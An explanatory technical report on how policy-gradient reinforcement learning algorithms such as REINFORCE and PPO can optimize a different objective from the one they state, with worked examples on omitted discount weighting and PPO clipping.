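# The gap between the objective a reinforcement learning algorithm states and the one it optimizes

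## What would it mean for a reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize its stated objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers developed the method on games, robots and control problems, and since ChatGPT's release in 2022 it has become a standard stage in training large language models.

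A paper that introduces a reinforcement learning algorithm usually states an objective, which is a formula for the quantity that training is meant to maximize, such as the expected total reward. The training code turns sampled rewards into small changes to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). Whether those changes increase the stated objective is a mathematical question, and for several widely used algorithms they do so only roughly or not at all.

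### A thermostat and a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce the field's vocabulary. The state is the room temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives each action a probability in each state.

Suppose that the room warms by 3°F in a step with the heater on and cools by 3°F in a step with it off. An episode starts at 65°F and lasts two steps, with a reward after each. Heating twice takes the room to 68°F and then 71°F, for a reward of 1 each time. The return is the sum of the rewards after discounting by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the return here is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

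The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards under the current policy. Suppose the policy flips a fair coin to decide whether to heat. From 68°F with one step left, the room reaches 71°F half the time and otherwise falls back to 65°F, so the value of that state is 0.5. Heating at the start therefore yields an average return of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. Leaving the heater off yields 0, because one more step cannot bring a 62°F room into range. The value of the starting state is the average of these two returns, 0.725. The advantage of an action is its average return minus the value of the state, which is +0.725 for heating and −0.725 for not heating.

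A language model fits the same scheme with some simplifications. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability. The response typically gets a single score once it is complete. That score may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people prefer) or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. Lambert explains that because the score applies to the whole response, implementations usually set γ = 1, and many treat the entire response as one action. The stated objective is then the average score over prompts and sampled responses.

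### From rewards to weight changes

Gradient ascent requires ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises the objective J fastest. In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary supervised learning, the score of a given response does not depend on θ, because a checker gives the same answer the same score whichever model wrote it. The weights affect only how likely each response is. Differentiating the scores in a batch with respect to θ would therefore give zero, so ∇J has to be computed by differentiating the probabilities of the responses.

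Write τ for a whole episode, P(τ) for its probability under the current weights and R(τ) for its return. Then

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ) [∇P(τ) / P(τ)] R(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

The middle step multiplies and divides by P(τ). This turns the sum back into an average over episodes that the policy itself generates, which a batch of samples can estimate, and the ratio ∇P/P is the gradient of log P. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the starting state, for each action and for each response of the environment. Only the action terms depend on θ, so

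∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The learner needs no model of how the room heats up.

The quantity inside the brackets is the REINFORCE estimator. Williams proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) that when all weights share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

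One refinement leads to the general theorem. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and the terms that pair an action with earlier rewards average to zero. Dropping them leaves γ^t Gₜ in place of R(τ), where Gₜ is the return counted from step t. The average of Gₜ for a given state and action is the action value Q (the 1.45 for heating in the example above), which gives the policy gradient theorem:

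∇J = E[ Σₜ γ^t Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a version of this in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They noted that it has no term for the policy's effect on which states the learner visits. A thermostat that heats more often will operate in warmer rooms, but Q already counts the resulting rewards. The factor γ^t is the outer discount weight. It always equals 1 when γ = 1, and much published code omits it for other values of γ.

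Leaving out the division by P(τ) can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a model has two responses to a prompt: a rare one with probability 0.2 and score 2, and a common one with probability 0.8 and score 1. A single weight sets the rare response's probability through the logistic function, so the derivative of that probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the derivative of the common response's probability is −0.16. The true gradient is 2 × 0.16 − 1 × 0.16 = 0.16, which favours the better response. If we sample responses and average score times ∇P without the division, the expected result is 0.2 × 2 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.16 = −0.064. This favours the worse response because it is sampled four times as often. Dividing by 0.2 and 0.8 cancels the frequencies and restores 0.16. Sutton and colleagues describe the division as a correction for oversampling the actions that the policy prefers.

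Practitioners also subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from every score. This doesn't change the average update, because ∇log π averages to zero (here 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2), but it does change individual updates. Without a baseline, drawing the common response moves the weight by −0.2 times the learning rate, away from the better response. After subtracting the average score of 1.2, the same draw moves it by +0.04 times the learning rate. A score minus its average is an estimate of the advantage, and most current algorithms use advantages in place of the theorem's Q.

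### Three gaps between intention and behaviour

Even when this mathematics is correct, designers can end up with a policy they did not want if the reward fails to capture their aim. For example, a thermostat whose sensor sits above the radiator can receive full reward while the room is cold. This problem is called reward misspecification. Training on human preferences always carries some risk of it because, as Lambert stresses, the reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

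A different gap occurs when the reward is correct but the code does not optimize the stated objective. The code instead optimizes an effective objective, if one exists, which is the function whose gradient equals the code's expected update.

A policy that does well on the effective objective in training may still pursue something else in situations training didn't cover, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example, a thermostat trained only in a hard winter could collect nearly all the available reward by heating constantly, but it would then overheat the house in July.

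This report is about the gap between the stated and the effective objective. The other two gaps matter here mainly because all three can produce the same visible misbehaviour but need different remedies. For example, improving the reward does not fix a faulty update rule.

In most machine learning writing, "optimizer" means the rule that turns a gradient into a step, such as Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. Here it means everything between rewards and weight changes, including the advantage estimates, any clipping or normalization, and the gradient method itself. This report uses the broader meaning because most of the gap between the stated objective and the optimized one arises before Adam receives a gradient.

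### How an update departs from its objective

On a strict reading, an algorithm optimizes its stated objective if its expected update points along that objective's gradient at every setting of the weights. REINFORCE meets this standard. As Nota and Thomas (2020) set out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, this guarantees only that the gradient shrinks to zero, under suitable conditions on smoothness, step sizes and noise. Training then approaches a point where the objective is locally flat, but its value there may be well below the best achievable.

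Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that an algorithm meant to raise the success rate p can optimize a different function of p when a checker marks answers right or wrong. In rejection sampling, for example, the code samples answers to a prompt, discards the wrong ones, and raises the average log-probability of the rest. The average of ∇log π over the correct answers is ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. (The match is exact if sampling continues until a set number of correct answers has arrived, and approximate if the number of samples is fixed.) Rejection sampling therefore multiplies ∇p by 10 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and by 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate, while plain REINFORCE multiplies it by 1 for both.

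How much this matters depends on the model. Davis and Recht point out that if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, the mean success rate and the mean of log p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, have the same optimum. Their optima can differ when improving the model on one prompt makes it worse on another. For example, a change that raises the success rate on one prompt from 10% to 20% and lowers it on another from 90% to 70% reduces the mean success rate from 50% to 45% but increases the mean of log p.

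Sometimes an algorithm optimizes a different objective by design. Sutton and colleagues cite VAPS, a family of methods by Baird and Moore that performs gradient ascent on a weighted combination of reward and the accuracy of the learner's value estimates. VAPS does not converge to a local optimum of reward unless accuracy is given zero weight.

If an update is not the gradient of any function, the question of what training maximizes has no exact answer. When an update with components F₁ and F₂ is the gradient of a smooth function of two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ must equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, because both are the same second derivative taken in a different order. The update (−θ₂, θ₁) fails this test because the two rates are −1 and 1. Following it in tiny steps moves the weights in a circle, and no function can keep increasing around a loop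 that returns to its starting point. Nota and Thomas applied this test to policy gradient updates that omit the outer discount weight and constructed a task in which the updates fail it at every setting of the weights.

An update that fails the test has no effective objective, but it may still improve the stated one. Suppose J = θ₁θ₂, whose gradient is (θ₂, θ₁), and the first weight has twice the learning rate of the second. The update (2θ₂, θ₁) is not the gradient of any function. Its inner product with the true gradient is 2θ₂² + θ₁², which is positive everywhere except at the origin, so small enough steps still raise J. Williams proved more generally that with unequal positive learning rates, the average REINFORCE update still points in a direction that increases the objective. Nota and Thomas add the case of temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value estimates. Its expected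 update is not generally a gradient, but it converges under standard assumptions when the estimates are linear in fixed features. Researchers have to check each algorithm separately to know whether its update improves the stated objective.

An update can match the stated gradient exactly in expectation and still produce a poor policy if the updates are too noisy or too few. Williams discusses a simple two-action learner, equivalent to REINFORCE without a baseline, that always moves towards the better action on average. It eventually settles on one action permanently, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. Williams compares this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. For example, a walk that starts midway between barriers at 0 and 10 and steps upwards 60% of the time still ends at 0 in about 12% of runs.

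An extreme form of this occurs when language models are trained on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 8 attempts per step, a correct answer appears in roughly one training step out of 1,250. In the other steps, plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 changes nothing. The update is exact on average, but a run of 500 training steps will probably never produce a correct answer to learn from. Long episodes add to the difficulty because a single reward at the end spreads credit evenly over every step of the episode. Williams gave this as the reason that REINFORCE was especially slow on such tasks.

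These are failures of optimization rather than changes to the objective, because the expected update is still the gradient of the stated function and no other function explains where the weights are heading. Larger batches, smaller steps and longer training help by reducing the noise or giving the average update more time to prevail. A better baseline also helps. In the two-response example, any baseline between 1 and 2 makes every update favour the better response without changing the average update. Larger batches don't fix rejection sampling, because they bring its update closer to the gradient of log p, and the mean success rate can still fall.

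## What happens when the discount weighting is left out?

When γ is below 1, the policy gradient theorem applies the discount twice: inside the action value Q, where it shrinks rewards that arrive long after the action, and outside Q, through the outer discount weight γ^t. Published code usually keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one:

True gradient: ∇J_γ = E[ Σₜ γ^t Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

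Common update: F = E[ Σₜ Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

J_γ is the expected discounted return, and Q_γ is the discounted action value. With γ = 0.99, the outer weight is 0.37 at step 100, 0.0066 at step 500 and about 0.00004 at step 1,000. The true gradient therefore depends almost entirely on the first few hundred steps, while the common update weights all steps equally.

In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) pointed out the omission in a family of methods that pair a policy with a learned value estimate. Some of the methods' inventors had claimed that their gradients were unbiased. In one of Thomas's simulations, the state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the learner does, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the action and the current state. The policy has a single weight θ, which is its average action in every state. With γ = 1, the best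 θ is about 0.5, the middle of the range. With γ = 0.5, nearly all the discounted reward comes from the first few steps, so the best θ is about 0.01. Algorithms with the outer weight reached the lower optimum, but those without it stayed near 0.5 for every γ that Thomas tried.

An action in this task affects only the immediate reward, so the discount inside Q has no effect. Leaving out the outer weight therefore removes all discounting, and the algorithm in effect optimizes the undiscounted return instead of the stated discounted return.

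### A task with no effective objective

In other tasks the common update is not the gradient of anything. Nota and Thomas proved this with the symmetry test described earlier.

Their task has two states. In state 1, action a₁ leads to state 2 without a reward, and a₂ ends the episode. In state 2, a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₂ earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. Each state i has its own weight θᵢ, and the probability of a₁ in that state is σ(θᵢ), where σ is the logistic function and σ′ is its slope.

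In state 1, a₁ is worth γσ(θ₂), because the reward arrives one step later and only if the policy then chooses a₁ again. In state 2, a₁ is worth 1, but the learner gets there only with probability σ(θ₁). The two components of the common update are therefore

F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

The common update has a factor of γ in one component, while the true discounted gradient has it in both and the undiscounted gradient has it in neither. F₁ changes with θ₂ at the rate γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and F₂ changes with θ₁ at the rate σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so the rates differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where both slopes are 0.25, the rates for γ = 0.9 are 0.05625 and 0.0625, a difference of 0.00625. The slope of the logistic function is positive everywhere, so the difference is never zero when γ < 1, and therefore no function has F as its gradient, even within a small region of the weights.

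This failure is harmless here. F is the undiscounted gradient with its first component multiplied by γ, as if θ₁ had a slightly lower learning rate than θ₂. Small enough steps still raise both the discounted and the undiscounted return.

Nota and Thomas also derived a general formula that locates the asymmetry:

F = Σₛ d(s) ∇V_γ(s)

where V_γ(s) is the discounted value of state s, and d(s) counts a visit at the start of the episode with weight 1 and each later visit with weight 1 − γ. To see why this works, take an action at step 2 with γ = 0.9. It affects the value of the state at step 0 with weight 0.81, at step 1 with weight 0.9 and at step 2 with weight 1. Multiplying by the weights in d gives 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. The same sum comes to 1 at every step, which is the uniform weighting of the common update.

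The visit counts d(s) depend on the policy, but F has no term for how they change with the weights. This omission makes the asymmetry possible.

### Exact updates that lead to the worst policy

Serious harm can occur when one weight controls the policy in several states. Nota and Thomas built a task in which every episode passes through two choices:

| | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | +1 | −1 |
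| Second choice | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

The policy takes a₁ with the same probability p both times. The expected undiscounted return is 198p − 99. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the expected return is 2p − 1. Both returns are highest when the policy always takes a₁.

With γ = 0, Q contains only the immediate reward. Under the common update, the first choice then contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), for a total of −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, for example, the contributions are +0.5 and −1. The true discounted gradient is +2p(1 − p), because it gives the second choice a weight of zero, and the undiscounted gradient is +198p(1 − p). Both gradients make a₁ more likely, but the common update always makes a₂ more likely. If training continues long enough, p approaches 0 and the discounted and undiscounted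 returns approach −1 and −99, the lowest values any policy can have. Larger batches would not help, because the calculation already uses exact expected updates.

A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when tasks are long. One way to build such an example is to add 100 idle steps between the two choices and 500 between the second choice and the reward or loss of 100. With γ = 0.99, the difference of 200 between those outcomes discounts to only 1.31 at the second choice. The common update is then (2 − 4 + 1.31)p(1 − p), or −0.69p(1 − p). The true discounted gradient multiplies the second choice's contribution by 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, which gives about +1.02p(1 − p). The common update again points the wrong way under both objectives.

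This problem differs from ordinary short-sightedness, which Nota and Thomas illustrate with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5 now, so training settles on the reward of 1. That choice is the worst one for the undiscounted return, but it maximizes the discounted return, which is what the designer asked for.

### What eight well-known papers said

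Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library: A2C/A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All eight omit the outer weight, but only one of the eight papers draws attention to this. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) later became a standard method for training language models.

The A3C paper wrongly presents the common update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected discounted return, and the ACKTR paper wrongly gives a formula without γ^t as the exact gradient of that objective. The SAC paper acknowledges that such methods do not typically optimize the discounted objective, but says that they optimize average reward instead. It cites Thomas, who had proved this only under a restrictive condition. Nota and Thomas judged three more papers misleading.

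Omitting the discount weight does not make these eight algorithms equivalent to the update F. Nota and Thomas revised their paper in October 2026, keeping the main theorem and the examples and setting out what the theorem leaves open. The theorem applies to the expected update summed over whole episodes, with exact action values and data from the current policy. It does not cover natural gradients, which rescale the update according to how strongly the policy's parameters affect its action probabilities (as in ACKTR). It also does not cover updates that replay old data or add a bonus for randomness, as SAC does.

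PPO and TRPO collect a batch of samples and then maximize a surrogate, which is an ordinary function of the weights computed from that fixed batch and has a gradient. The theorem concerns the update as the policy, and therefore the data, changes. A PPO step can follow the gradient of its surrogate exactly even if the sequence of surrogates corresponds to no single objective.

### Half of the undiscounted gradient

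Most researchers who set γ = 0.99 want to maximize the undiscounted total reward, which is also what they report. They use γ to reduce noise, since a reward that arrives 500 steps after an action mostly reflects other events. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) explicitly treats total reward as the goal and the discount as a setting of the algorithm that trades bias against variance. For that goal, the relevant comparison is between F and the undiscounted gradient.

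Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, showed that F is one part of that gradient. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a short derivation. The expected reward at any step equals the discounted value of the current state minus γ times the value of the next one. Adding these up over an episode counts the starting state's value once and each later state's value 1 − γ times. The undiscounted return is therefore

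J = Σₛ d(s) V_γ(s)

with the same d(s) as before. By the product rule,

∇J = Σₛ d(s) ∇V_γ(s) + Σₛ V_γ(s) ∇d(s)

The first sum is the common update. The second describes how the policy changes which states the learner visits. An undiscounted Q would already include this effect, but Q_γ omits part of it because it gives later rewards less weight.

The task with one shared weight shows how large this part can be. With γ = 0, the missing sum is 200p(1 − p), because the second choice determines whether the learner reaches the state worth 100 or the one worth −100. Subtracting it from the undiscounted gradient of 198p(1 − p) leaves the −2p(1 − p) calculated above.

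Tang and colleagues use the decomposition to explain why dropping the outer weight often helps. Simulated robot tasks commonly last 1,000 steps, but γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The true discounted gradient would give almost no weight to the last 900 steps, which count fully in the evaluation. The common update at least trains the policy on them. Raising γ to 0.999 instead generally made performance worse in Tang and colleagues' experiments with PPO.

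Their result also requires that the episode end because of the state, for example when a robot falls over. Many benchmarks violate this condition. If the episode instead ends at a time limit, such as 1,000 steps, the result holds only if the learner's input includes the time. In their experiments, gradually reducing the weight of updates near the time limit generally improved on PPO's uniform weighting. Adding the time to the state also improved on it, but less reliably.

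Following a partial gradient does not guarantee improvement, as the shared-weight task shows. However, Nota proves that the missing sum is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so F approaches the undiscounted gradient as γ approaches 1. If training raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as the step size falls, the gradient of the undiscounted return shrinks to zero, just as in ordinary gradient ascent. But the constant can be very large, because the proof multiplies the number of states by the largest possible return. The bound is therefore little help in judging whether a γ of 0.99 is close enough to 1 in a given task.

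Thomas's average-reward interpretation has a similar structure. In a task that never ends, the average reward per step equals (1 − γ) times the average of V_γ over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The gradient of this average reward has one part from changes in the values and one from changes in the visits. Thomas proved that the natural-gradient algorithms without the outer weight follow the average-reward gradient if the part from the visits is zero, for example because actions have no influence on which states occur. In most control problems, actions do have this influence, as when a thermostat's actions affect the temperatures it will face.

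### When the omission matters in practice

Nota and Thomas's two main examples are tiny, and the algorithms they reviewed work well on many tasks. One explanation is that leaving out the discount weighting does harm only when the policy shares parameters between states. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) discusses a convergence result for policies with separate parameters for each state. With exact action values, policy gradient updates reach the best policy under any weighting of the states, as long as the total weight each state receives over training is infinite. The weighting then affects only how fast the policy improves in each state. With shared parameters, improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another, and the weighting determines which state is favored.

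Wu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms*, make a related argument about experience replay, in which the learner reuses stored data. Replay changes the mix of states in the objective, but a policy that acts optimally in every state is optimal for any mix. They also attribute the success of the common update to a small approximation error when γ is near 1. The slides for their paper list all eight reviewed algorithms as "not estimating any gradient", a stronger claim than Nota and Thomas's revised theorem supports.

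A neural network always shares weights between states, so it matters how much return is lost by leaving out the discount weighting. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) analyses a task in which the learner earns 1 by taking a₁ in one state and then a₂ in the next. If the network cannot tell the two states apart, the best it can do is choose a₁ with probability 0.5. The common update, which omits the weighting, instead settles where γ(1 − p) = p, so p = γ/(1 + γ). The resulting return is a fraction 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best one, which is 89% for γ = 0.5, 99.7% for γ = 0.9 and 99.997% for γ = 0.99. Pan and colleagues describe this result as highly suboptimal, but at typical values of γ the loss in this particular task is too small to worry about.

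Their experiments found larger effects. They trained policies on simulated control tasks with episodes of 200 steps, using plain gradient ascent. Without the outer weight, performance was much worse in two of five tasks, balancing a pole and reaching for a target. In the other three, both versions quickly got stuck at a similar level. Three common techniques reduced the gap:

- a smaller learning rate
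- an adaptive gradient method, either Adam or the closely related RMSProp
- KL regularization, which here penalizes large changes to the policy's probabilities in a single update

Combining RMSProp with KL regularization also brought the policies trained with and without the outer weight closer together in all five tasks. This is weaker evidence than the performance results because both versions started each round from the same policy. A technique that limits how far the policy moves would tend to keep them close even if it did not change the direction of the error. None of the three techniques would help in the shared-weight task, where the update has the wrong sign, because they would only change how fast the policy gets worse.

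Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested more directly why the mismatch can help. They began with the case where the goal is undiscounted reward and only the value estimates are discounted. They ran PPO on simulated robots with five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 and found that the best value was always below 1.

Lower noise is part of the explanation, but other tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is not all of it. In one, they trained the value network on extra sampled outcomes for each state, which should reduce noise. The extra data did little harm with γ = 0.99 but significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks with γ = 1. They infer that the network generalizes less well when it has to predict distant rewards.

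In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the discount with a fixed horizon, which shortens the prediction problem without scaling down the noise. An intermediate horizon usually worked best. When they made the network learn every horizon up to 1,024 steps, regardless of which one the policy used, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. This suggests that the horizon affects performance through the internal features the network learns. They therefore describe the discount as a trade-off between bias, variance and representation.

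They then considered the case where the goal really is discounted reward, so the true gradient includes the outer weight. They compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version in 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of them, even though they scored both by discounted return.

To find out why, they split the common update into the correct part, with weight γ^t, and the remainder, with weight 1 − γ^t. They used the correct part to train the policy that controlled the robot, and the remainder to train a second policy that shared most of the network but did not act. In 5 of the 8 combinations, this version roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training. The late steps in those tasks seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared features.

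Zhang and colleagues also built tasks in which this help would turn into interference. They reversed the sign of the reward once γ^t had fallen below 0.05, which for γ = 0.95 happens at step 59. Rewards after that point hardly affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO still gives them full weight. On these tasks it did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of the 12 combinations. Few real tasks reverse their rewards partway through, so this result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. It also suggests that trouble arises only when the late part of an episode calls for different behaviour from the early part and the network cannot keep the two apart.

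Restoring γ^t does not always help, even when the goal is to maximize discounted reward. Thomas warned that the corrected algorithms waste most of their data when γ is small, and recommended them only where optimizing the discounted return is essential. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) adds that the factor lacks theoretical support when the learner trains on a batch of separate state-action pairs. It proposes leaving the sampling unchanged and correcting for the difference between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions.

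### Why the problem disappears at γ = 1

If γ = 1, the outer weight γ^t is 1 at every step, so omitting it changes nothing. The asymmetry in the two-state task is zero because it contains the factor 1 − γ. In the shared-weight task, the common update becomes 198p(1 − p), which is the correct gradient.

Language models are usually trained without a discount (γ = 1). A discount would mainly shift credit towards the last tokens. With γ = 0.99 and a response of 1,000 tokens, the return from the first token would be only 0.00004 times the score, while the return from the last token would be the full score.

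Many language-model methods use inaccurate advantages for individual tokens, but at γ = 1 this need not bias the gradient. *SeeUPO* (2026) analyses a common method that takes a response's total reward and subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time, and it has written half of a solution that it will complete correctly 90% of the time. A next token that leaves those odds unchanged has an advantage of zero. The method gives that token +0.4 on average, because it subtracts the prompt's average of 0.5 instead of the current value of 0.9. Every possible next token receives the same extra 0.4, so the error cancels in the expected update, as a baseline does.

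*SeeUPO* proves that the expected update then equals the gradient of the undiscounted objective, and that a bias appears when the objective uses γ < 1. This problem can therefore return when developers train a model to act over many turns, such as a coding assistant that edits a program and runs tests. If they discount by 0.95 per turn and omit the outer weight, an action after 20 turns influences training nearly three times as much as it would under the discounted objective.

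## Does clipping do what PPO's formula says?

Setting γ = 1 removes the discounting problem, but PPO departs from the policy gradient in another way. Generating samples takes a lot of time and compute, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the batch comes from a policy that is slightly out of date. Clipping is meant to stop the policy from moving so far that the old samples no longer give a good estimate of the gradient.

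Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from a standard correction for outdated samples. In a given state, the average advantage under the new policy equals a weighted average over actions drawn from the old one:

Σₐ π_new(a) A(a) = Σₐ π_old(a) [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] A(a) = E_old[ r A ]

The factor r is the importance ratio. If an action had probability 0.5 when the old policy sampled it and now has probability 0.6, then r = 1.2. The unclipped surrogate is the average of rA over the batch. The gradient of r is r∇log π, so at r = 1 each sample contributes A∇log π, the usual policy gradient term, to the surrogate's gradient.

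Away from r = 1, the surrogate is only an approximation, because the states in the batch and the advantages still belong to the old policy. Suppose that a reward of 1 requires two correct choices in a row, and that a wrong first choice ends the episode. The policy makes the choices correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both 0.5 at first, so the expected reward p₁p₂ is 0.25. The first choice has an advantage of ±0.25. The second has an advantage of ±0.5, but only half of the episodes reach it. The surrogate is therefore

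0.25(2p₁ − 1) + 0.5 × 0.5(2p₂ − 1) = 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂ − 0.5

The surrogate's slope in each probability is always 0.5. The true objective's slopes are p₂ and p₁, which start at 0.5 and rise to 0.6 when both probabilities reach 0.6. At that point the surrogate has increased by 0.10 and the true objective by 0.11.

The larger danger is noise. The unclipped surrogate is linear in the probabilities, so a flexible policy maximizes it by giving probability 1 to whichever action has the highest estimated advantage, even if that action was merely lucky in this batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore proposed a clipped version:

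L = E_old[ min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio r outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint, and ε is often 0.2. The formula reduces to min(r, 1 + ε)A when the advantage A is positive and max(r, 1 − ε)A when it is negative.

### When the gradient vanishes

With ε = 0.2, one sample contributes to the gradient as follows:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
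|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raises the probability | raises the probability | zero |
| Negative advantage | zero | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

*BAPO* (2025), which proposes an adaptive clipping range, writes the same rule as two conditions: a sample with a positive advantage contributes to the gradient only while r < 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage only while r > 1 − ε. The rule is deliberately asymmetric so that training can correct mistakes. If a good action has become so much less likely that its ratio is below 1 − ε, it still contributes to the gradient.

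On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the size of this step depends only on the surrogate's gradient and the optimizer. If the code takes only one step per batch, clipping never has any effect.

The clip also doesn't pull back a ratio that has already left the clipping range. Consider an action with an advantage of 1 whose probability, initially 0.5, is the logistic function of a single weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, plain gradient ascent moves the ratio to 1.12 and then to 1.24, where the gradient vanishes. With a learning rate of 2, the first step moves it to 1.46. The gradient there is also zero, so the ratio stays at 1.46 for the rest of the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (Zhu and Rosendo, 2020) compares PPO with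 variants that replace the flat part of the surrogate. In the "rollback" variant, the surrogate slopes downwards beyond the range, which pushes the ratio back.

Samples also affect one another through shared weights. Tomar, Shani and colleagues note in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) that even when an action's own gradient is zero, its probability still changes as the rest of the batch updates the network. Clipping therefore makes large ratios less likely but does not prevent them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratio in a batch consistently exceeded 1 + ε on a simulated humanoid robot.

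A better measure of safety is how far the weights have moved since sampling. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between the true gradient and the surrogate's gradient is at most a constant times that distance. In the two-choice task, for example, each slope is off by 0.1 after the probabilities have moved by 0.1. The bound holds for the surrogate without clipping and for a clipped version, so a short distance keeps the error small whether or not the clip acts.

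Döring and colleagues use this bound to show what repeated steps cost. Suppose training uses C batches with K steps on each, a learning rate of η and exact gradients. After k steps on a batch, the weights have moved by at most ηkG, where G limits the size of the surrogate's gradient, so the error is at most RηkG. Averaging the squared errors over the K steps gives the second term of their result:

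smallest squared gradient reached ≤ 2Δ₀ / (ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G² / 6

Δ₀ is the initial shortfall from the best possible return. Using more batches shrinks the first term but not the second. The factor (K − 1)(2K − 1)/6 is 0 for one step per batch, 3.5 for four and 28.5 for ten, so reusing samples heavily requires a smaller learning rate to keep the same guarantee. When the learning rate is well below its ideal value, the extra steps can still speed up training.

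The theorem covers a close variant of PPO. It assumes bounded rewards, smoothly changing policies and well-behaved advantage estimates, and it keeps the outer discount weight that PPO's code omits. The variant's clip also removes every sample whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of the advantage. An action with a positive advantage whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 therefore has no gradient, although it would have one in standard PPO.

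### Why the same ratio means different things for rare and common tokens

The range limits relative changes in probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage may rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.5 to 0.6, before its gradient stops. The upper clip never affects a token that starts above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833, because its cap would be greater than 1. For a token at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08.

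*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the upper clip allows a token to gain at most ε times its old probability, though other samples and large steps can still push it past that limit. If a rare but useful token gained exactly 20% per batch, it would need 22 batches to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5.

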